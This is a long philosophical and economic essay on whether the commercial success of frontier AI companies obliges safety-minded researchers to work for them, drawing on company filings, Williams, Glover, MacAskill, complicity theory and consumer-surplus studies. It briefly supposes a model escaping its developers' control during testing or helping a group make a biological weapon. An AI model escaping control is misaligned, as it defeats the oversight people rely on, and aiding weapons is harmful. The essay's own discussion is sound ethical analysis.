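# Does an AI company's commercial success oblige safety-minded researchers to join the market?

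## The argument, its four versions and the reply

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Some researchers with the skills these companies want also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they hope to make one less likely. People in the field disagree about whether such safety-minded researchers should work for the companies, stay outside them or oppose them. The companies' commercial success supplies one argument for joining: so many people use these products that anyone worried about the technology ought to be helping to make them. Call this the argument from demand. In steps, it runs:

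1. Hundreds of millions of people use or buy the products of frontier AI companies.
2. Safety-minded researchers have skills that would help to make those products.
3. Therefore safety-minded researchers ought to help make them.

The wording of the argument is a reconstruction, since no signed statement of it in this bare form has been found. The closest published texts are Anthropic's explanations of its own strategy.

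### How large the demand is

Nobody seriously disputes step 1, but the figures behind it vary in quality. OpenAI's own count put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The figure of 100 million for November 2023 also comes from OpenAI and is the first in a list of its past disclosures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). On 2 December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users on consumer and business plans combined, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing.

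Anthropic has far fewer customers but more revenue. It went public on 19 November 2026. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes the sale as the biggest public stock offering ever, and it raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To list its shares, the company had to publish its finances. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and $4.59 billion for all of 2025, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. US rules require an auditor's opinion on the annual accounts in a prospectus but not on the interim accounts, so the quarterly figure is best read as unaudited.

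OpenAI is still a private company, and no public filing confirms the $10 billion in revenue reported for the same quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first published the figure, citing one unnamed person who described what the company had told investors. Mediasat reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has since given the same figure.

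Annualised revenue deserves less weight than any of these numbers because it projects a short period over a full year. Friar said in December that ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $3 billion a year. *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, explains that she had extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday, when online shopping peaks. She also said she did not want to oversell the number.

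"Use or buy" in step 1 covers two different facts. OpenAI has about thirty times as many users as Anthropic, which disclosed some 40 million customers, though the two companies don't count quite the same thing. Anthropic is well ahead in revenue, about a quarter of which comes from its five largest customers. User numbers therefore mostly count people who pay nothing, while much of the revenue comes from the budgets of large firms. Anthropic treats individual users partly as a route to those firms. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlights the prospectus's description of them as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it.

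### What the conclusion claims

Step 3 contains two loose expressions, "ought" and "help make", and the argument looks better than it is while they stay loose.

Suppose Anthropic offers a researcher a job and she declines. If she had a duty to accept, declining was wrong. If she had only a reason to accept, she may have had a stronger reason to take a post at a university or a government institute. If she had only a permission, accepting would not have been wrong, but she needed other grounds for deciding whether to accept. An argument that establishes only a permission can still matter a good deal to someone who had feared that taking the job would be wrong.

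The jobs also differ. Safety work aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Capabilities work makes systems more able, faster or cheaper. Product work turns a model into something people can use. These kinds of work can overlap. OpenAI's "dots", AI agents that act without waiting for a prompt, can now pay for purchases, and the user confirms every payment. An engineer who builds the payment feature is doing product work, but the confirmation step is also a small piece of safety work. Still, a researcher who thinks that more capable AI is the danger will see a large difference between testing models and speeding up their training, and step 3 leaves that difference out.

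Steps 1 and 2 describe what people do and what researchers are able to do. To reach the conclusion, one must also show that the products ought to exist, or at least will exist anyway, and that this particular person ought to help make them. The number of users doesn't establish either point, but four further claims might.

### Four ways to fill the gap

The benefit version makes the most natural addition, that use is evidence of benefit. On this view, people return every week, and some of them pay, because the product does something for them, so anyone who helps make it does good. Anthropic asserts that its product benefits people in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on how it wants its models to behave. It writes that Claude "creates direct value" for the people it deals with and, in turn, for the company and the world.

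Weekly use is decent evidence that users gain something. Economists try to measure that gain as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay. Use is weaker evidence that the gain exceeds the cost of providing the product. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", so investors are covering part of the cost and today's user numbers reflect prices below the full cost. Use is hardly any evidence about the effects on people who are not party to the sale, and the safety-minded researcher fears harm to everyone, including those who never opened an account. Anthropic accepts the general point in its constitution, where it says that helpfulness is undesirable when it creates serious risks to the world. This version of the argument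 gives a researcher who is convinced that the products do more good than harm a reason to work on them, but she has the same kind of reason to work on vaccines or drains.

The inevitability version holds that the size of the market shows someone will build the product no matter who abstains. If one researcher stays away, another takes the job, and if one company stops, its customers go to a rival. Anthropic makes a careful form of this argument in its constitution, where it calls its own position a "calculated bet": "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The argument depends on that condition. The user and revenue figures make it very likely that somebody will keep selling chat assistants and coding tools. They are much weaker evidence about whether, or how soon, somebody will build systems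 far more powerful than today's, because that also depends on investors, governments and what researchers themselves decide to do.

The reasoning here is also somewhat circular. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. Other companies can reason about Anthropic in the same way. "Regardless" therefore partly describes choices that the companies have made in response to one another.

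Granting the "if" still does not create a duty to join, because it counts against joining as much as for it. If someone else would do the same work (usually called replaceability), a researcher changes nothing by joining or by staying away. She cannot dismiss the harms as inevitable and still take credit for the benefits. She may, however, be able to answer the charge that joining would bring a catastrophe closer, which gives some support to the view that joining is permissible. To show that she has a reason to join, she must also argue that she would do the job differently from whoever would otherwise hold it.

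According to the multiplier version, a safety improvement to a product with a billion users protects a billion people at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a change to ChatGPT spares one weekly user in a million some serious harm. With 1.2 billion users, that is 1,200 people a week. The same change to a product with 10,000 users would spare one person about every two years. The size of the user base matters to this version of the argument, which also favours safety work in particular, so it is the most attractive of the four to a safety-minded researcher.

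The sum needs two corrections. First, if a colleague would have made the same change a month later, the researcher's contribution covers only the people affected during that month, about 5,000 in the example, and not every user from then on. Second, the sum should also account for mistakes, since they reach every user too.

A more serious difficulty is that the multiplier applies only to harms that grow with the number of users. Many harms do. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's admission in the prospectus that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood, and a researcher who studies them at a company with a vast user base could do a great deal of good. But the catastrophes that most concern safety-minded researchers need not grow that way. A model could help one competent group make a biological weapon even if that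 group were its only customer, and a model could escape its developers' control during testing, before anyone has bought it. The number of weekly users is close to irrelevant to those dangers.

Anthropic endorses something like the revenue version, on which sales give a careful company the means to do research and the standing to influence others. It writes in its constitution that Claude is central to its commercial success, "which, in turn, is central to our mission". Its first reason is that success lets the company do research on frontier models. Its second is that success gives the company more influence on AI development at large, including policy and industry norms. The second reason includes the hope of a race to the top, in which a successful, careful company leads its rivals to adopt higher safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar line on the day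 of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces his statement that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

The constitution passage describes Anthropic's strategy and does not claim that people outside the company owe it their labour. Anthropic writes that commercial success "allows us" to do certain things, and "us" is the company. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, a legal commentary, likewise takes commercial success to be a means of sustaining the company's research. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), does set out a requirement, but for the company itself. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects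 and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The filing also states, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", a line quoted in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

The strategy may be sound. Anyone who wants to study the most capable models needs access to them, and few institutions other than large companies can pay for the computing power to build them. But the money comes with obligations. According to figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. That is more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September,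 so it can pay what is due within twelve months, but to pay the rest it will have to sell far more than it does now or keep raising capital. Amodei promised on listing day that the company would take as long as safety requires and would not bend to business pressure, but commitments of this size create such pressure.

The step from the company to the individual is weaker still. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, but that average does not show how much one more employee would add. The revenue version of the argument also applies to any kind of job. If whatever raises sales serves the mission, then capabilities work serves it, perhaps better than safety work does. A researcher who thinks capabilities work is dangerous would then be obliged to do it to fund research into the danger. She might accept that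 trade, but she would need to believe that the company is unusually careful, that its influence is real, and that her own work would add to that influence. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are not evidence for any of these beliefs.

### The reply

The simplest form of the reply is that demand explains why companies supply a product but does not show that a given person should help supply it. Companies offer salaries because customers pay, or because investors expect that customers will, and people apply for the jobs. This explains the supply without anyone acting from duty. For example, hundreds of millions of people drink instant coffee, and a good food chemist could improve it, but she does not wrong them if she works for a water company instead.

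Strong demand may even reduce the need for any one researcher to join. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion can advertise a post widely and pay well for it. It may still struggle to find people with rare skills or unusual judgement, in which case the argument for a particular researcher joining depends on whether she has them.

The reply that demand creates no duty defeats only the bare argument. It does not show that the products are bad, that joining is wrong or that refusing is admirable, and it does not by itself give a researcher a reason to decline a job. Each of the four versions adds a premise about benefit, replaceability, reach or influence, and someone who accepts one of them can still say that a safety-minded researcher has a strong reason to join, even if she has no duty to. Answering that claim requires comparing what would happen if she took the particular job with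 what would happen if she did something else.

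## Moral philosophy: can demand create a duty to supply?

### The same argument about cigarettes

If wide use of a product obliged people with relevant skills to help make it, doctors would be obliged to help make cigarettes. About a billion people smoke, and doctors understand nicotine, dosage and the lungs. Almost nobody thinks doctors have this obligation. So if safety-minded researchers ought to help make AI products, the reason must be something other than the number of people who use them.

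AI differs from tobacco in its benefits and harms. Smoking kills about eight million people a year and does smokers little good, whereas people use chatbots to write code or make sense of a tenancy agreement. A defender of the argument from demand may cite this difference to reject the comparison with tobacco, but would then be arguing from benefits and harms rather than from demand.

The defender would do better to accept part of the conclusion. Perhaps some doctors *should* work for tobacco firms, developing products that deliver nicotine without smoke. If a billion people are going to inhale something every day, a doctor who makes it less deadly might save more lives than she would in a clinic.

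This is a respectable position, but it concedes that the doctor's reason for joining comes from the deaths rather than the demand. If cigarettes were harmless, a billion smokers would give her no particular reason to join. Her reason also applies only to work that could reduce the deaths, so it doesn't extend to a colleague who makes cigarettes taste better. Sales figures don't show that it is a good reason either, because the firm might sell the new product alongside cigarettes instead of replacing them, or she might do more good at a company that makes nicotine patches. Low-tar cigarettes are a discouraging precedent. Many smokers drew harder on them and took in much the same smoke, while the word "light" on the packet reassured people who might otherwise have quit.

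The same reasoning applies to AI companies. A researcher who joins one to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon resembles the doctor who works on the smokeless product. One who joins to speed up training needs a different argument, most commonly that somebody else would do it anyway.

### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised a case in 1973 based on that thought. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* follows his telling closely. George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits his choices, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen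 on it either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research forward faster.

Williams used the case to criticize utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

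Williams had two objections to this advice, which *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College class notes, separates. The first concerns what he called negative responsibility. A utilitarian holds George as responsible for what he lets other people do as for what he does himself, so if George refuses, he is responsible for his rival's weapons. The second, which mattered more to Williams, concerns integrity, by which he meant something closer to wholeness than to honesty. A person's actions should come from the convictions he has built his life around. The utilitarian asks George to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and to drop it whenever a stranger's plans change which choice does the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* treats the worry that moral theory can alienate people from their deepest values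 as one of two commitments behind all his work.

Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. He thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, so he did not hold that people must always act on their convictions. He objected to the idea that the total of good and bad consequences is the only thing to consider.

A safety-minded researcher may feel about more capable AI roughly as George feels about chemical weapons. If she does, integrity gives her a reason to refuse capabilities work, even if a keener applicant would take the job. It gives her no similar reason to refuse safety work at the same company, since her conviction about the danger draws her to that work. Someone who thinks any contribution to the company is a betrayal will disagree, and Williams gives no way to show that she is wrong.

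The Online Ethics Center, a collection of teaching material on professional ethics, has a more commercial version of George's problem. Gerald objects to pesticides and is considering a job with a company that makes them. His friend Allen tells him that somebody else will take the job and do the work if he doesn't. One commentary accepts that this may be true but argues that it has no direct bearing on whether Gerald should compromise his values. A second commentary gives more weight to consequences. It finds some merit in another friend's suggestion that Gerald take the job and do it badly, because an effective employee might discover deadlier pesticides. It also doubts that many people would follow Gerald's example if he refused.

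Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. A consequentialist can answer Williams by counting the damage to George's integrity among the results of taking the job, as misery at work and a bad conscience at home. If taking the job still has better results overall, she will say that refusing it puts George's integrity ahead of the lives of the people whom the rival's weapons will kill.

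This reply matters for the argument from demand because strict consequentialism is the easiest way to turn a reason into a duty. If a researcher must always do what has the best results, and joining an AI company has the best results, then refusing is wrong. But that duty comes from comparing all her options, and user numbers matter only as evidence of how many people each option would affect. The same theory would oblige her to resign, or to campaign against the company, if that did more good.

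### What "someone else will do it" leaves out

Another philosopher, Jonathan Glover, carefully examined the older chemist's remark in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He considers a scientist who admits that his country should not be developing chemical weapons but points out, correctly, that if he declines the work, another scientist will do it. Glover observes that if this excuse works, it is hard to think of anything it would not excuse, since somebody can always be found to take a job even as a hired killer. Yet he leans towards consequentialism himself, so he cannot simply dismiss the excuse.

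Glover starts with the weaker claim that one person's act makes only a *small* difference. Imagine a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, and each has plainly harmed somebody. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice should count as a fraction of the total harm and never as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

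The principle of divisibility applies to a large company. Suppose that a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year. Each has, on average, brought it forward by nearly nine hours, which is a small contribution but still counts. A researcher who says that her own work makes no difference is reasoning like the bandit who thinks that taking one bean harms no one. The principle also supports safety work, since a very small reduction in risk counts if it reaches enough people.

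It does not cover every case. Glover distinguishes harms that grow by degrees from results with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where one more vote changes nothing unless it makes or breaks a tie. Some AI catastrophes may have such a threshold, because a model either escapes its developers' control or doesn't. In those cases, how much a researcher's contribution matters depends on the chance that it tips the result.

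People often respond to the claim that one's act makes no difference by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover finds this little help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he notes that the description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person is waiting to take the job. When that fact is included, asking what would happen if everyone acted this way tends to give the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did. If it is left out, the answers may differ, but acting on the answer about everyone can produce a much worse result. For example, a state that disarms because it would be good if all states disarmed may be the only one to do it.

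Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who accepts the weapons job gives up whatever useful research he might have done, while the rival who would otherwise get it would probably not have chosen his own projects for their social value. Accepting also makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues, whereas refusing on principle makes it less respectable and leaves the scientist free to criticise the field without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thinks that acts of moral independence help to "create a climate where social pressures are less". Sometimes the effect reinforces itself in what he calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. One researcher's refusal might make the next easier, although nobody can predict where such a spiral would begin.

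Glover also raises two good objections to taking the job and working slowly. A scientist who does just enough to avoid dismissal has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, and people who have lost their self-respect tend to behave worse. A safety-minded researcher who took a capabilities job to quietly slow the work would face both problems.

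Side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover imagines a scientist whom nobody in the profession notices, with a large family and almost no chance of other work. In his case, the balance may favour taking the weapons job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) states the underlying view that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference.

Many people will resist that conclusion. Glover calls their position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doubts that they always choose correctly. The principle assumes that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm, and he thinks few defences of that assumption survive scrutiny. He argues that people who take the principle too far become possessive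 about their own virtue, and that others suffer as a result.

So on Glover's view, the researcher has to look at what would follow if she took this job. He gives her no general permission to do harmful work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway, and no general duty to refuse such work just to avoid taking part in it.

### MacAskill on careers

William MacAskill applied this kind of reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise, is one life a week. She makes a larger difference if she instead takes a lucrative job and gives most of her pay to excellent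 charities, because the person who would otherwise have held that job would probably have given away very little.

MacAskill also defends careers that many people find objectionable. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, and a replacement would have emitted just as much carbon dioxide. Then her taking the job leaves nobody worse off through emissions, and her donations do good. If she emits slightly less than the replacement would have, she even benefits the people she seems to be harming. MacAskill argues that she is therefore unlike a surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs, because the surgeon makes the victim much worse off. He does not extend the defence to hired killers or child traffickers, whose careers he calls reprehensible.

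MacAskill's argument could not establish a duty to join an AI company, because he ranks careers by the altruistic reasons for them and explicitly leaves obligation aside. It might show that joining is permissible. It also implies that a safety researcher can claim less credit, since the next applicant would have prevented some of the same accidents.

Two years later 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that MacAskill had co-founded, partly withdrew the argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) reported that people were using the argument to dismiss both the harm they would do in bad jobs and the good they would do in valuable ones. The argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If the true impact is half as large as it looks, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An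 employer may fail to fill a skilled post, and the best candidate may be far better than the second best. The organisation apologised for presenting the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs.

Benjamin Todd, another founder of the organisation, points out a further complication in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). If Sophie declines the charity post, the person who takes it leaves another post open, somebody leaves a third post to fill that one, and so on. Working out what difference Sophie makes therefore means adding up the effects along the chain. The chain strengthens the case for joining an AI company to do safety work, because the applicant whom the researcher displaces may do useful safety work elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if a capabilities researcher declines a post, the company may hire someone from a rival instead, leaving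 the industry as a whole with one fewer researcher.

80,000 Hours also raised an objection that no estimate of replaceability can answer. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Sophie's defence may survive this objection because, on MacAskill's assumptions, she leaves no one worse off. But a person who shoots someone has done something to the victim and is not a bystander, even if another person would certainly have fired.

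### Taking part in what others do

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz explains how people can be complicit even when no individual's contribution makes a difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have happened even if any one crew had been absent. Kutz holds that the crews were still accountable because each man intended to do his part in a joint effort. On this view, a fully replaceable researcher would also be accountable if what her company does is wrong.

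In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. A person's complicity is more serious if the main wrong is worse, if she contributes more to it, if she acts knowingly and freely, or if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also allow that a complicit act can be right. In the 1990s aid agencies fed Rwandan refugees in camps that the organisers of the genocide controlled, so the food sustained killers as well as children. An aid worker could reasonably have stayed, while recognising that she was contributing to something terrible.

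By this standard, a safety researcher at an AI company is usually less complicit than a capabilities researcher, because she contributes less to the danger and does not share the aim of building more powerful systems as fast as possible. But her work may still help the company release a model, and her presence may reassure people who would otherwise have objected. She can be complicit only if the company is doing wrong. Selling a coding assistant is not obviously wrong. Exposing everyone to a substantial risk of catastrophe without their consent is much more plausibly wrong, and it could be wrong even if the catastrophe never came.

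In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, commenters disagreed about how much to blame people who take jobs at AI companies. Drake, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, argued that working at an AI company takes less of a failure of moral character than working at a tobacco company, even though its effects could be much worse. Another commenter called this special pleading, replying that tobacco kills about eight million people a year while superhuman AI could kill all eight billion of us. He thought people judge the tobacco worker more harshly only because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco. He added that AI workers have heard the warnings, some from their own chief executives.

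Drake agreed that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than a typical job at a tobacco company, and that someone who shared all his critic's beliefs would show a worse failure of character by taking the AI job. But he argued that most employees do not share those beliefs. A third commenter objected that ignorance doesn't cancel responsibility, giving the example of someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud. Drake accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance might be a fair charge.

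The safety-minded researcher cannot plead ignorance, because she thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To defend her work, she needs to believe that it makes a catastrophe less likely. Drake believes his does, though he puts the chance that it is a horrible mistake at around 25 per cent. The tobacco comparison therefore applies most strongly to the people who worry most about AI and take ordinary jobs in the industry anyway.

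Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, has defended a more permissive view. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful overall, and thinks they are right to work there.

He sets out the difficulties in a footnote. By default, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever her institution is doing, so if the institution does net harm, she probably will too. Her particular work can have the opposite effect, but she has to check this case by case and allow for her own bias. Even if the results are good, taking the job might break a moral rule that does not depend on results. It might also be the wrong choice under some versions of decision theory, the study of rational choice, which tell a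 person to choose as if she were also deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. A researcher who thinks "they will go ahead anyway, and I would be more careful" should then ask what happens if every careful researcher thinks so, since together they might staff the company they fear.

Carlsmith doesn't resolve these questions. He relies on a strong intuition about people he knows, and concludes that if the intuition is reliable, showing that a company does net harm is not enough to show that nobody should work there. This modest claim seems right. For example, a safety inspector can be justified in working at a dangerous factory. But an intuition about admired colleagues, from someone about to join them, is weak evidence about the industry in general, and it supports only a permission for some people to take some jobs.

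Elsewhere in the same piece, Carlsmith discusses the companies racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He makes a related point about decision theory. Some competitors would press on whatever anyone else decided, so a careful company cannot assume that its own restraint would make them hold back. Likewise, a cautious researcher who turns down a job cannot assume that an enthusiast would turn it down too. Carlsmith also denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. So Carlsmith, who did take the job, rejects the benefit version of the argument from demand, at least for the systems that worry him most.

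### What researchers owe to people exposed to harm

A better argument for a duty treats users as people whom a product might hurt and leaves aside what they want to buy. It runs:

1. AI products expose hundreds of millions of people to a risk of serious harm.
2. Some researchers could substantially reduce that risk at modest cost to themselves.
3. Anyone who can substantially reduce a risk of serious harm to others at modest cost owes them that help.
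4. Therefore those researchers owe help to the people exposed.

Step 3 is plausible. Peter Singer made a similar principle famous in 1972 with the example of a passer-by who must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins his clothes. The size of the user base is now relevant, since more users can mean more people at risk.

The number of users is still an imperfect measure of danger, because the worst dangers need not grow with it. Someone who has never used a chatbot may even have a stronger claim to protection than a user, because she didn't accept the risk and got no benefit from the product.

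The argument is weakest in assuming that the sacrifice is small. Changing careers is a bigger sacrifice than ruining one's clothes, although AI companies pay well enough that money may not be the problem. The researcher might have to abandon other valuable work or accept limits on what she says in public. Carlsmith, for instance, agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. If she objects to the company as George objected to the laboratory, joining will also mean acting against her convictions, and a salary won't make up for that.

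If a researcher can help people at a modest sacrifice, she owes them help, but the argument does not show that she must give it as an employee. Suppose a firm rents out leaky boats on a lake. A carpenter who sees a family sinking should throw them a rope, and if she knows why the boats leak, she should probably tell the firm and the harbour authority. But she does not wrong the firm's customers by declining to work in its boatyard.

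A researcher has similar choices. She can test released models and report what she finds, advise a regulator, or publish a safety method that any company can use. But an outside tester may see a model only after its release, a regulator may lack the power to act on good advice, and a company may ignore a published method because it slows the product down. An employee may be able to examine a model during training and argue against releasing it, and for some problems that access could be decisive.

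So a duty to take a job is possible, but only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a company is about to release a model with a dangerous flaw, only one researcher can fix it in time, and the company lets only employees work on the model. If the company would use her fix, and a few months' work would be a small sacrifice for her, she may well be obliged to take the job. Her obligation would end once the flaw was fixed. The company's obligation would be stronger, because it created the danger and could remove the need for her to join by giving her access as an outsider.

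Another complaint is that a researcher who stays away leaves the hard work to others. Glover discusses a case from Lyons in which several people are pushing a car uphill. If one stops, the rest have to push harder and can fairly object. He thinks a voter who stays at home is different, because this doesn't make voting more tiring for anyone else. According to Pomona College's notes, however, failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. On either view, colleagues inside AI companies may have a fair complaint against a researcher who could easily help and does nothing, but not against one who spends that time testing their employer's models from a university.

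## Economic studies: what a large user base shows about benefit

The benefit version of the argument from demand depends on inferring benefit from use. Economists have a standard way to do this, and they have recently applied it to AI.

### What people would accept to give AI up

Economic studies start from revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they value than their opinions are. If a man pays $3 for a coffee, it must be worth at least $3 to him. Using a free product is weaker evidence. Someone who opens ChatGPT every week without paying shows only that she values it more than anything else she could do with those few minutes. She counts as one weekly user whether it saves her ten hours of work or settles an argument about a film.

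Economists ask a user how much they would have to pay her to stop using a product. The smallest sum she would take is her willingness to accept. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, this sum equals her consumer surplus, because a user who gives up a paid product also saves its price, and she takes that saving into account when she answers.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, economists who specialise in free digital goods, made an early estimate of Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI, putting it at roughly $97 billion for 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reproduces the passage from their August 2025 newspaper article. Slides by Collis show that the estimate multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for twelve months. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from these tools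 in the United States that year.

In a later, fuller study, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American adults in July 2025 and used answers from another 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools "for one month starting tomorrow morning" in exchange for a single sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They built a demand curve from the share who refused at each amount. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average willingness to accept, and the amount at which half refuse is the median.

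The average value users placed on AI rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying the second figure by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. New users account for the growth since March, because the average value per user fell slightly.

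These large sums support the benefit version. Sales figures also seem to understate what consumers gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total for the United States with an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on such tools in 2025. They don't count the gains to firms, which provide much of Anthropic's revenue.

Individual valuations vary widely around the average, however. In March 2026 the median was only about $11.50, so half the users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less, while 12 per cent refused even $500. The method caps valuations at $500, so this 12 per cent accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average, and might account for more if the offers had gone higher. An earlier demand curve in Collis's slides shows a similar pattern, with 44 per cent of users willing to give up AI for a month for one dollar. A large user base can therefore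 include many people who barely value the product and a minority who value it highly.

Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer a hypothetical offer differently from a real one. They argue that this bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the growth in the figures more reliable than their level.

The question covered *all* AI tools, so the $183 billion measures what Americans gain from having any such tools at all. It is a poor guide to what one company adds, let alone one more employee. The study found no significant difference between the valuations of people who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and its finding on people who use several tools suggests that the average user can easily substitute one for another. If Claude disappeared, most of its users could switch to something nearly as good, so they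 would lose far less than $124.50 a month.

### The social media trap

The method also assumes that when one person gives up a product, everyone else keeps it. This assumption matters little for coffee, but it can matter a great deal for a collective trap, which is a product people use because others do, even though they would prefer that nobody used it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap in social media. They asked more than 1,000 students at American colleges about TikTok and Instagram. The students had no reason to exaggerate how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts, because they knew the researchers would later pick a sum at random and pay it to those who had said they would accept that much.

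The researchers first asked each student how much they would have to pay her to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They then asked how much she would need if they were also offering every other participant at her university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much she would demand, or be willing to pay, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including her own.

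Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) give the published averages in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the same experiment. A negative average means students would pay to be rid of the platform.

| Average value of four weeks of the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if they alone deactivate | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if others are offered money to deactivate too | $39 | $37 |
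| Users, if all participants deactivate | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, if all participants deactivate | −$43 | −$9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is unsurprising, because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The change of sign in the third row is the important result. The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to leave by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together.

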